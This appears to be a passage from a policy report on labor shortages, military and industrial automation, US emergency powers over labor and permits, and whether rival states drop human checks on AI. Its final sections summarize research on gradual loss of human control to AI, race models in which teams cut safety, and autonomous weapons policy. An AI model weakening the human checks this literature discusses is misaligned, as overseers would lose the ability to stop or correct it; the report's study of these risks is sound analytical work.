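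At the end of March 2026, Japan's forces had 217,701 people for 247,154 posts. UA.News' *Japan boosts military personnel support amid staffing shortage* cites a defense ministry forecast that the forces will shrink to 180,000 people in 2035 and 130,000 in 2045 if the trend continues. It may not continue, since recruitment rose by 15% in fiscal 2025, the first increase in six years, after the government improved pay and conditions, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인력난 시달리던 자위대…6년 만에 신규 채용 증가*. The 11,177 people recruited that year were still only 57% of the 2023 target.

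The government also plans to reduce the official number of posts and widely use AI-controlled uncrewed systems, according to the newspaper Yomiuri, as cited by Zerkalo.az. Support and headquarters units would lose posts first. Some of those posts may disappear without a machine replacing them, since the government wants to merge military facilities as well.

### Russian and Ukrainian losses

The war in Ukraine has removed far more people from the workforce than peacetime military competition does. In January 2026, CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, including up to 325,000 killed, and that Ukraine had suffered 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 killed. Millions of Ukrainians have also left the country.

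Russia's army and arms factories compete for the same men. In 2024 the city of Moscow offered new recruits up to 5.2 million rubles, then about $60,000, for their first year. Employers had to raise wages to keep up, and unemployment fell to just over 2%. High wages should make robots more attractive, and in 2024 President Putin set a goal for Russia to rank among the top 25 countries in robot density by 2030. But several of the largest foreign robot makers stopped selling to Russia after it invaded Ukraine, which has made robots harder to get.

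Ukraine has lost a larger share of its workers, so it more closely resembles Britain in 1809. Yet it has used robots to replace people mainly at the front, and its drone workshops still rely on hand assembly.

### Welders for submarines

Rivalry with China has increased the US Navy's demand for ships, and shipyards can't find enough people to build them. The Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year but has been getting about 1.2. It estimates that submarine builders and their suppliers need to hire around 140,000 people over ten years. At some yards, at least half of new workers have left within a year.

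The shortage of workers in U.S. shipyards has less to do with aging than South Korea's shortage does. Shipyards and their suppliers let many skilled workers go when orders fell after the Cold War, and beginners can often earn similar pay in easier jobs. The Navy has advertised for workers and funded a 16-week training course in Virginia. In late 2024, Congress approved extra money for submarines, partly to raise workers' pay.

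The US Navy has paid for automation, though not always for the jobs that lack workers. In December 2025 it announced $448 million for planning software from Palantir. The Navy said that in a trial at one submarine builder, the software cut a scheduling task from 160 hours to under ten minutes. That could keep welders from waiting for parts, but it doesn't automate the welding. Welding robots work best on flat panels and repeated joints, while much of a submarine consists of pipes and cables in cramped spaces. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Navy had spent more than $5.8 billion supporting shipbuilders and their suppliers over ten years without fully determining whether the spending had been effective.

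### What governments chose instead of machines

Governments short of soldiers and workers have tried several ways to find or keep people, often while also using machines, so shortages do not lead directly to automation.

| Shortage | Measures to find or keep people | Measures to use machines |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's armed forces | More career soldiers and civilians; shorter service proposed | Drones and AI border surveillance |
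| Japan's armed forces | Better pay and benefits; later retirement proposed | Drones and other uncrewed systems |
| South Korean and Japanese employers | More foreign workers | Industrial robots |
| Chinese employers | Retirement ages rising since 2025 | Industrial robots and humanoids |
| Russia's army and arms factories | High pay; prisoners and foreign fighters in the army | A national robot target |
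| Ukraine's armed forces | Draft age cut from 27 to 25; no fixed end to service | Drones and ground robots |
| US submarine builders | Advertising, training and higher pay | Planning software and some robots |

Higher pay is the most common response to shortages. Ukraine keeps soldiers for longer, whereas South Korea's president wants to shorten service because young men dislike the draft. Countries may accept immigrants for some jobs but not others. Japan had a record 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, but its defense minister has ruled out foreign soldiers, according to Japan Today's *Koizumi rejects proposal to recruit foreigners for Self-Defense Forces*. A country that refuses to recruit foreign soldiers has one fewer alternative to drones, but its factory owners may still be able to hire Vietnamese welders and put off buying robots.

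### How much of the automation aging explains

The 35% from Acemoglu and Restrepo describes differences between countries, so it doesn't mean that aging caused 35% of all automation. Robots per thousand workers also rose almost fivefold in the countries that aged slowly, from 0.4 to 1.9. Cheaper and better machines presumably explain much of that increase.

China is the most important case. The UN projects that its population aged 15 to 64 will fall by about a quarter by 2050, from nearly a billion people. In a typical fast-aging country, the ratio of older to middle-aged people rises by 30 points between 1990 and 2025. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, that rise would add about 48 robots per 10,000 workers over 21 years. China added more than twice as many, about 115 per 10,000 workers, in the five years to 2025.

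The comparison is rough. China's figure covers only manufacturing workers, which makes it look larger, and a company today would probably install more robots in response to the same shortage because they can do more for less money. Even so, aging probably explains less than half of China's recent increase. The rest isn't necessarily due to rivalry, since China was also catching up from a low base and building the world's largest electric car industry.

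Aging and the ordinary pursuit of profit explain enough of factory automation in general that it should be attributed to rivalry only where there is separate evidence, such as a subsidy that changed what companies bought. The link to rivalry is clearer for military automation. If South Korea had no hostile neighbor, it could respond to a shortage of young men with a smaller army, and it would have much less need for machines to guard the border.

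## Emergency powers over labor rules and permits

A shortage of workers gives a company a reason to buy machines, but a union contract may forbid their use, or a new plant may wait years for permits. Governments have special legal powers for wars and emergencies that could remove some of these obstacles. The United States is a good test of how far such powers reach, because it has a broad law on defense production and courts that can overrule a president.

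### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Three parts of it remain in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I gives government orders priority, Title III pays for new capacity, and Title VII covers, among other things, agreements between companies.

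Under Title I, the government can put a priority rating on an order, and the supplier must fill it before unrated ones. Suppose a toolmaker finishes two forging presses a month and already has 24 on order. Without a rating, a shell plant would wait about a year for a press. With one, it would get the next press, and each of the 24 earlier orders would arrive two weeks later. The military would automate sooner and other buyers slightly later, but the total number of presses would rise only if the toolmaker expanded.

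The priority power does not cover employment contracts. A rating can put an order for a robot ahead of other orders, but it can't force anyone to work or suspend the terms a union negotiated.

Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. The government can also install its own equipment in a private factory, which is the act's most direct route to automation. Some incentives worth more than $50 million need an act of Congress, but presidents can, and often do, waive that requirement in an emergency or to avoid a serious shortage.

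Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for 2027 alone, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. It may not get all of this. Much of its industrial request depends on a party-line budget bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November.

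The money doesn't necessarily go to automation. Republicans set aside $1 billion for the Defense Production Act in 2025, with energy projects in mind. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for coal power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports up to $150 million more for refineries. Together, these projects could receive about three quarters of the $1 billion, and none is mainly meant to replace workers. More electricity would help automated factories, but a coal export terminal won't. Some of the October announcements also featured Republicans in close races, so security may not have been the only consideration.

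Voluntary agreements let competing companies coordinate with some protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 President Trump authorized the Pentagon to arrange them for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Michael Cadenazzi, who is responsible for industrial policy at the Pentagon, wants companies to work out supply problems together. Such an agreement could set common standards for machines and programs, which GAO wanted for numerical control in 1974. But a company that profits from its own standard can stay out.

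### Lost powers and a short lease

The original act went further, with seven parts that included powers to requisition property, limit wages and settle labor disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. These powers came closest to giving a president control over factory work rules, but Congress let them expire in 1953.

The rest of the act needs regular renewal, and most of it lapsed on 30 September 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, expected contractors to feel the loss of priority ratings most. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that Congress restored the act in November, with a new expiry date of 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the service's February 2026 update.

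A temporary spending law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extended the act again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the law, sets the new end date at 11 December 2026. The act therefore appears to be in force in November 2026, but only for a few more weeks. The House voted to renew it through 2031 as part of the yearly defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, but Congress had not finished that bill by mid-November. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so another extension seems likely.

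### Wartime strikes and seized plants

During the Second World War, the U.S. government had much stronger powers over labor. Soon after Pearl Harbor, union leaders promised not to strike, and the National War Labor Board settled disputes instead. The board's rules helped unions keep their members, and membership grew by several million during the war.

Many workers struck anyway. After large coal strikes in 1943, Congress passed the Smith–Connally Act over President Roosevelt's veto. The act let the president seize a plant or mine where a labor dispute threatened war production, and made it a crime to encourage a strike at a seized site. But it kept the existing terms of employment in place there unless the board approved a change, so seizure was a poor way to introduce machines that a union contract prohibited.

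Government seizure of a company could break resistance to changes in who did a job. In August 1944, white transit workers in Philadelphia went on strike because the company had begun training Black workers to drive trolleys. Roosevelt had the army take over the system, the strike collapsed within days, and the training continued. Seizure could also help a union. A few months earlier, soldiers had carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after the company defied the National War Labor Board in a dispute with its union.

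### The steel case of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He had no law like Smith–Connally to authorize the seizure. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, said a president's power to give such an order had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered seizure as a remedy for strikes when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, and had rejected it. Black also said that commanding the armed forces in Korea didn't entitle Truman to take over mills at home. The Defense Production Act still allowed requisitions at the time, but the government hadn't followed the required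 procedure, which it considered too slow.

Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that presidents have the most power when Congress has authorized what they do and the least when they act against its wishes. When Congress has said nothing, their power is less certain and may depend on the circumstances.

A president who ordered a port to automate in defiance of its union contract would probably be acting in the weakest of Jackson's categories of presidential power, because federal law protects collective bargaining and Congress let the Defense Production Act's powers over labor disputes expire. Congress could give the president this power in a new law, so *Youngstown* limits presidents acting alone more than it limits the government as a whole.

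### The meatpacking order

The best-known recent use of the Defense Production Act in a labor crisis was to keep people at work. In April 2020, when COVID-19 outbreaks among workers were closing meat plants, President Trump signed an order giving the agriculture secretary the act's priority powers over meat and poultry processors. The order did not itself reopen any plant, but it helped companies and federal officials resist local health departments that wanted plants closed. The companies also hoped it would protect them from lawsuits by sick workers.

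A congressional committee later counted at least 59,000 infections at five large meat companies during the pandemic's first year. Carcasses vary in shape, and a machine that cuts them well takes years to develop and install, so robots could not solve the problem in April 2020. Tyson, one of the five, announced a $1.3 billion automation plan in late 2021, when it was struggling to hire. The labor shortage seems to have encouraged automation more than the emergency order did.

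### Dockworkers and automated ports

American ports are a better test, because the machines exist and a union contract limits their use. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike on 1 October 2024 at ports from Maine to Texas. Under the Taft–Hartley Act, a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. President Biden refused to use this power. The strike ended after three days, when employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years. The two sides had not yet agreed on automation.

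In December Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders. He wrote afterward that the money automation saved was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. The employers' group replied that modern technology would increase port capacity and strengthen supply chains. The union made its own security argument, that hackers could attack automated terminals.

The contract that workers ratified in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without human involvement. Employers can still introduce partly automated machines if they agree with the union on staffing. The port of Virginia already has cranes that stack containers largely by themselves.

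National security policy for ports has focused on who makes the cranes. A Chinese company, ZPMC, built about 80% of the large cranes that unload ships in American ports, and officials worry that China could use them for spying or shut them down. In 2024 the Biden administration tightened cybersecurity rules, supported domestic crane production and put a 25% tariff on Chinese cranes. None of these measures requires cranes to run without operators, and the tariff makes replacing an old crane more expensive. A federal grant program for ports does not fund fully automated cargo equipment that would cause a net loss of jobs.

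GAO reported in 2024 that the ten largest American container ports all used some automation, with mixed effects on performance. Those mixed results also weaken the security case for automation. A president would find it harder to side with the union if automated terminals clearly moved more military cargo in a crisis.

An earlier dispute on the West Coast suggests that emergency law may reopen ports without settling disputes over automation. In 2002 employers wanted cameras and scanners to take over some of the work of clerks who tracked containers. They locked the dockworkers out, and President George W. Bush used the Taft–Hartley Act to reopen the ports, partly because the military needed them. The resulting court order got cargo moving but did not impose the technology, which employers won through bargaining in return for job guarantees and better pensions. A 2008 contract gave employers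 more freedom to automate, and a few terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach are now extensively automated.

No president has seriously tried to use security law for automation, so these cases don't prove that it could never defeat a port union. Trump agreed with the union, so he had little reason to try. The ILA's success is better evidence of its political influence than of its legal protection.

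### Permits, land and federal employees

Permits are easier to change, because federal agencies issue many of them. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office in January 2025. The Interior Department then introduced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects on federal land. These cut environmental reviews from as long as a year to 14 days, and fuller reviews from as long as two years to about 28 days. In May the department approved a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review.

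If an automated plant normally took two years to get permits and three to build, a 28-day review would bring its opening forward by almost two years. Faster permits don't make a particular plant more automated, but new plants usually need fewer workers than old ones. However, a federal approval may be only one of several a project needs. New York state officials have opposed the Constitution Pipeline, which received the $42 million mentioned above.

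The government can also provide land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centers and power plants.

A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would allow more waivers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the president could waive "relevant" regulations to buy critical technologies faster and to speed up permits for the infrastructure needed to make them. The bill doesn't say which regulations are relevant. It would also let agencies spend the act's money on recruiting and training workers, so its sponsors do not see automation as the only answer to labor shortages. Other provisions would restrict the act. Priority orders would require a declared emergency or natural disaster, and subsidies would last one year, with renewals of up to 180 days. The limit on subsidies could make it harder to keep a munitions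 plant ready for a decade, as surge capacity requires.

Unions have been easier to remove inside the government. Federal law lets a president exclude an agency from collective bargaining if its primary work is intelligence, investigation or national security. In March 2025 Trump used this power to exclude much of the federal workforce, including most of the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Unions sued, but appeals courts let the policy take effect while the cases continued. In December 2025 the House voted to reverse it, with 20 Republicans joining the Democrats, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

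The policy could make it easier for managers at arsenals and repair depots to replace workers with machines, though automation was not its stated purpose. No similar exclusion lets a president end bargaining at a private port or factory. The federal unions also lacked the dockworkers' good relationship with Trump.

### Chinese rulings on dismissal because of AI

China's only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, and dockworkers couldn't negotiate a ban like the ILA's before ports such as Qingdao and Shanghai built highly automated terminals. Even so, Chinese companies can't dismiss workers just because a machine can do their jobs.

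Beijing's labor authorities published one such case in December 2025. A mapping company had employed a man to collect data by hand, then switched to automated collection using AI and dismissed him. Chinese law allows dismissal, with notice and compensation, when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out a contract. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and didn't count as such a change. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a worker who had refused a new post with a large pay cut.

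These rulings raise the cost of automation without forbidding it. A company that lawfully dismisses a worker usually owes him one month's pay for each year of service, and twice that if the dismissal is unlawful. A worker who earns 80,000 yuan a year and has stayed ten years would get about 133,000 yuan for an unlawful dismissal. If the company replaced him with a 160,000-yuan robot, it would recover its money in 3.7 years instead of two. It could avoid the payment by moving him to a reasonable alternative job, waiting for him to retire, or building a new plant with fewer workers from the start.

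Chinese officials also have reasons to be cautious. With youth unemployment high, the labor ministry said in January 2026 that it was preparing measures to deal with AI's effects on employment. A government that fears unrest may protect some jobs even when workers can't organize to defend them.

### Safety qualification

Approval of new manufacturing methods has been harder to speed up than permits, even though the military largely writes its own requirements. Waiving the tests for shells from a new machine would endanger the military's own gun crews, while skipping an environmental review mostly puts other people at risk.

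A priority rating can get a metal printer delivered sooner, but the parts it prints must still be qualified, meaning tested to show they are strong enough. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on how the cost and time of qualification hold back 3D printing, according to a release carried by Newsroom America. The Defense Production Act helps here mainly by letting the government demand information from companies. If the survey finds duplicate tests, the military could drop them without accepting weaker parts.

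## Whether states give up human control to keep pace

Armies usually insist on testing ammunition from new machines, but some researchers doubt that governments will be as careful with AI. They expect that a state will act faster if it lets software make decisions instead of waiting for people to make them, and that this would push its rivals to do the same.

### The argument and its sources

The argument runs as follows:

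1. Automation gives a state a military or economic advantage.
2. Human checks take time, which reduces the advantage.
3. A state that drops its checks gains on rivals that keep theirs.
4. Each state therefore drops its checks, although all of them would prefer that everyone kept them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without anyone deciding to give it up. An organization first uses AI for emails and paperwork, then for whole projects, and eventually for supply chains too large for any person to manage. Its competitors do the same to keep up. After a while, people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the software off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. An army would be in the same position, because switching off its automated defenses would leave it weaker than its enemies.

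They also worry that officials in an AI race might knowingly accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI, much as some people during the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to losing to the Soviet Union. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. This is a warning about how officials might reason, and it doesn't show that any of them have accepted such odds.

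*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people would also lose power over their own governments. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave governments a reason to provide schools and political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can ignore them more easily, and a state whose AI systems did the work and guarded the borders would need even less. People could lose this power even if every AI system did exactly what officials told it to.

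Rivalry is only one reason they give for states to make this change. AI could also make administration cheaper, and it wouldn't take bribes or build its own political following. An autocrat who fears a coup would want soldiers that can't disobey even if his country had no foreign enemies. So a government that automates its police or army may not be responding to a rival.

### A race in which caution costs speed

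*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical version of the argument. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

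Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

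More rivals lead to less safety, because a team that expects to win only one race in five bears little of the risk it adds. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ = 2, meaning that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
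| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capability increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

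The model fits a race to build one decisive invention better than it fits the automation of factories and ports. A state that automates its shell plants a year after its rival hasn't lost everything, so it has less reason to gamble. That would change if robots could build robots and each year's delay doubled the gap.

The model also assumes that cutting safety always saves time, but a check can save more time than it takes. At the shell plant in Mesquite, the Army didn't make General Dynamics show that its equipment could produce the right shell, and the plant is now years late.

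### Whether rivals can hold back together

In later models, rivals can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes one by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies face a disaster that would harm both. The companies can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The result about hidden capabilities is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. The difference probably comes from timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that Fudenberg and Koh's companies observe each other's progress and react to it, whereas the teams in the older model choose their safety level once.

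A made-up example shows why it matters whether rivals can react. Two equally strong states are competing for a prize worth 100. If both pause, they share it and get 50 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 42.5. Both would rather pause together than race together. But a state that races while the other pauses can expect 85. A pause is therefore stable only if each state would notice the other racing in time to start racing too.

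*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same 15% risk to work out when a pause would be in both states' interest. That depends partly on how sure they are about what it takes to build superintelligent AI, since a confident leader has more reason to race.

Some experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of people played a simple race. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90% depending on the group.

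The researchers found no difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, though they had expected more caution at 90%. Players who disliked risk in a separate test weren't more careful either. The clearest pattern, from an unplanned analysis of 338 players, was that the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 80% higher after an opponent had just done so. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

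This supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, but it isn't strong evidence about states. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas losing control of a powerful AI system could harm everyone. Generals also have staffs to advise them, laws to follow and years to reconsider.

### Why armies might keep people in charge

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that there is an AI arms race. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defense budget. The Pentagon has since asked for far more money for autonomous systems and drones, though many drones use little AI. Scharre thinks countries are instead competing to adopt the technology well, since an army that gets tanks first gains little until it works out how to use them. His research center, CNAS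 (2025), similarly expects countries that spread AI through society to benefit most, which is close to Ding's view of earlier technologies.

If Scharre is right, an army gains little by dropping human checks before it has learned to use the machines. Armies also tend to change slowly, partly because they can't be sure what works until they fight. But Scharre doesn't think this will protect human control forever. He expects the question to be settled on the battlefield over several decades, and quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asking how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made worse but faster decisions. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he also warned that merely believing in an arms race could lead countries to cut corners on testing.

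Commanders have their own reasons for caution, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill its own side or ruin a plan that depends on it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think war could push armies to deploy unsafe AI, but only if the gain in speed outweighs their preference for reliable systems. They call this part of their analysis speculative. But if an automated system made fewer mistakes than a tired soldier, commanders who wanted reliability would have a reason to give up human control.

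The danger of hacking is a more lasting reason to keep people. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. In 2019, the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro switched some plants to manual operation after an attack locked its computers, and retired employees came back to help. A company trying to save money might not keep enough people who can do this, but a state that expects an attack has a stronger reason to pay them, so rivalry can also preserve human control.

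### Decisions to use force

Some weapons already fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot. Since at least the 1980s, navies and armies have had air defenses that can find and shoot down incoming missiles once a crew switches on the automatic mode. Scharre says countries have rarely used these modes in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet that had been misidentified as missiles, killing three people. The batteries were fully crewed, but the crews had only seconds to question the computer's output.

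The main American rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. Some weapons are exempt, including crew-supervised defenses against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon can therefore skip the review when pressure from rivals is greatest. It can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

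Officials in the current administration have put more weight on speed. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he described military AI as a race. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" between people and AI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes this kind of reasoning as the belief that removing safeguards will make a country secure.

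In May 2025, Hegseth had already cut about half the staff of the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons. His main reasons were that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save money. The cut clearly weakened a check on new weapons, but the evidence that rivalry motivated it is weak.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed how the military could use Anthropic's Claude AI models. Anthropic's terms barred their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from working with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He said current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that the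 country might eventually need them.

In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The contract language it published bars using its AI to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That version was evidently still in force, but if the Pentagon loosened its policy, the contract's limit would loosen too.

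The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon won't let a supplier set the limits, and that a company that refuses may lose the work to a competitor. It doesn't show that the military had decided to remove people from decisions to kill, and Pentagon officials said they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement.

In Ukraine, jamming pushes both armies to reduce human control over drones. Pilots steer most drones remotely, but an enemy can cut the radio link in the last few hundred meters. Both sides have therefore added software that keeps a drone on course toward a target the pilot has already chosen, though the pilot may no longer be able to call off the attack. This fits well with the argument that states give up human control to keep pace, because relying on the pilot until impact has become a military weakness, and an army that removes that reliance hits more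 targets.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, particularly a weaker one that was losing ground to its rivals. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to help launch a retaliatory attack if its leaders were dead. But the agreement is evidence that two rivals can see the same danger in automation and accept a limit, at least where neither expects to gain much from deciding faster.

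### Supply and transport

Ukraine has gone furthest in using robots to carry supplies. Drones make the last few kilometers to the front so dangerous that soldiers often can't drive or walk there in daylight. Ukrainian forces said in late 2025 that ground robots, mostly small wheeled or tracked carts, delivered up to 90% of supplies to positions around Pokrovsk. That figure covers only one of the worst parts of the front. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, which would also include evacuating the wounded and some attacks.

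A person usually drives each robot remotely, often with help from someone flying a drone overhead to watch the route. Others load and repair the robot. The 22,000 missions come to about 240 a day. If each took a crew of three a full day, around 730 people could have done them all. That would be a small number for such a long front, though it leaves out the people who train the crews or make the robots.

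The robots keep soldiers off the road, but a driver in a bunker still controls the delivery and can stop the cart or turn it around. The army uses them to lose fewer people to Russian drones. No delivery company would pay for carts that the enemy destroys so often. This is strong evidence that war extends automation to jobs that would not be profitable in peacetime, but little evidence that armies give up control to achieve it.

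The US Army has had less reason to hurry. It has worked for years on convoys in which a soldier drives the first truck and several driverless trucks follow. That soldier chooses the route, so the system needs fewer drivers but keeps someone in charge. The Army has tested dozens of these trucks, but people still drive its supply convoys.

Federal law gives American repair depots a reason to keep people. It requires the Pentagon to maintain a core ability to repair its equipment with government employees and facilities, so that skilled people are ready in an emergency. Congress was mainly concerned about depending on contractors, but the law also makes it harder to replace a depot's whole workforce with machines that only their manufacturer understands.

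### Who can stop or repair an automated line

A factory can have very few workers and still be under firm human control. The Japanese company FANUC has let robots build other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time. Its managers still decide what the plant makes, and engineers who understand the machines can shut the plant down and repair it.

Mesquite, by contrast, had plenty of workers, but some of them say the supplier withheld the passwords to its machines. If so, they couldn't change the settings. Similar problems affect military equipment more widely, because manufacturers often keep the software and technical data needed for repairs. In 2025 Army leaders said they would seek repair rights in new contracts, but Congress dropped broader repair provisions from that year's defense bill. In such cases, people lose control because of a supplier's business terms, which have little to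 do with foreign rivalry.

Rivalry has given chipmakers a reason to add ways to stop their machines. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, and its customer TSMC could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. People could still stop production, though they might do so from the Netherlands rather than the factory floor. Hackers could also try to use the remote switch.

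| Case | What happened to the workers | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's supply robots | Fewer soldiers travel to the front | The remote driver, while the link works |
| FANUC's unattended production | Almost none on the line | The company's managers and engineers |
| Patriot batteries in 2003 | Full crews stayed | The crew, with only seconds to decide |
| Mesquite shell plant | Many stayed, often with nothing to do | Partly the supplier, which held the passwords |
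| Chip plants in Taiwan | Skilled workers remain | TSMC on site, and ASML remotely |

An automated line becomes dangerous in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe when stopping it would do more harm than letting it run. A munitions plant in wartime could reach that point even with dozens of people working there, because its managers couldn't risk losing a week's shells. They would still be able to shut the line down, but would have no good opportunity to do so. This form of the argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on reckless officials or very intelligent software. It also predicts that control will disappear gradually, which makes it difficult to test.

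One way to test whether people can still take over automated factories would be to run the factories by hand for a day each year and record how much they produce. If that output fell toward zero over time, people would be losing the ability to take over. Armies already practice working without satellite navigation for much the same reason.

### Signs from 2026

President Trump has made winning his main reason for rejecting limits on AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. This is close to the argument's fourth step, in which a state drops its checks because its rivals would otherwise gain on it. But he was talking about regulating AI companies in general, not announcing a decision to remove people from any particular weapon, port or factory.

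Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. But if each government exaggerates the other's determination, both could drop checks to keep up with a rival that isn't trying to overtake them.

After Trump met Xi in September, the US government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China called it simply an AI dialogue in its own statement. Neither side has promised to slow down or to keep people in charge of anything new.

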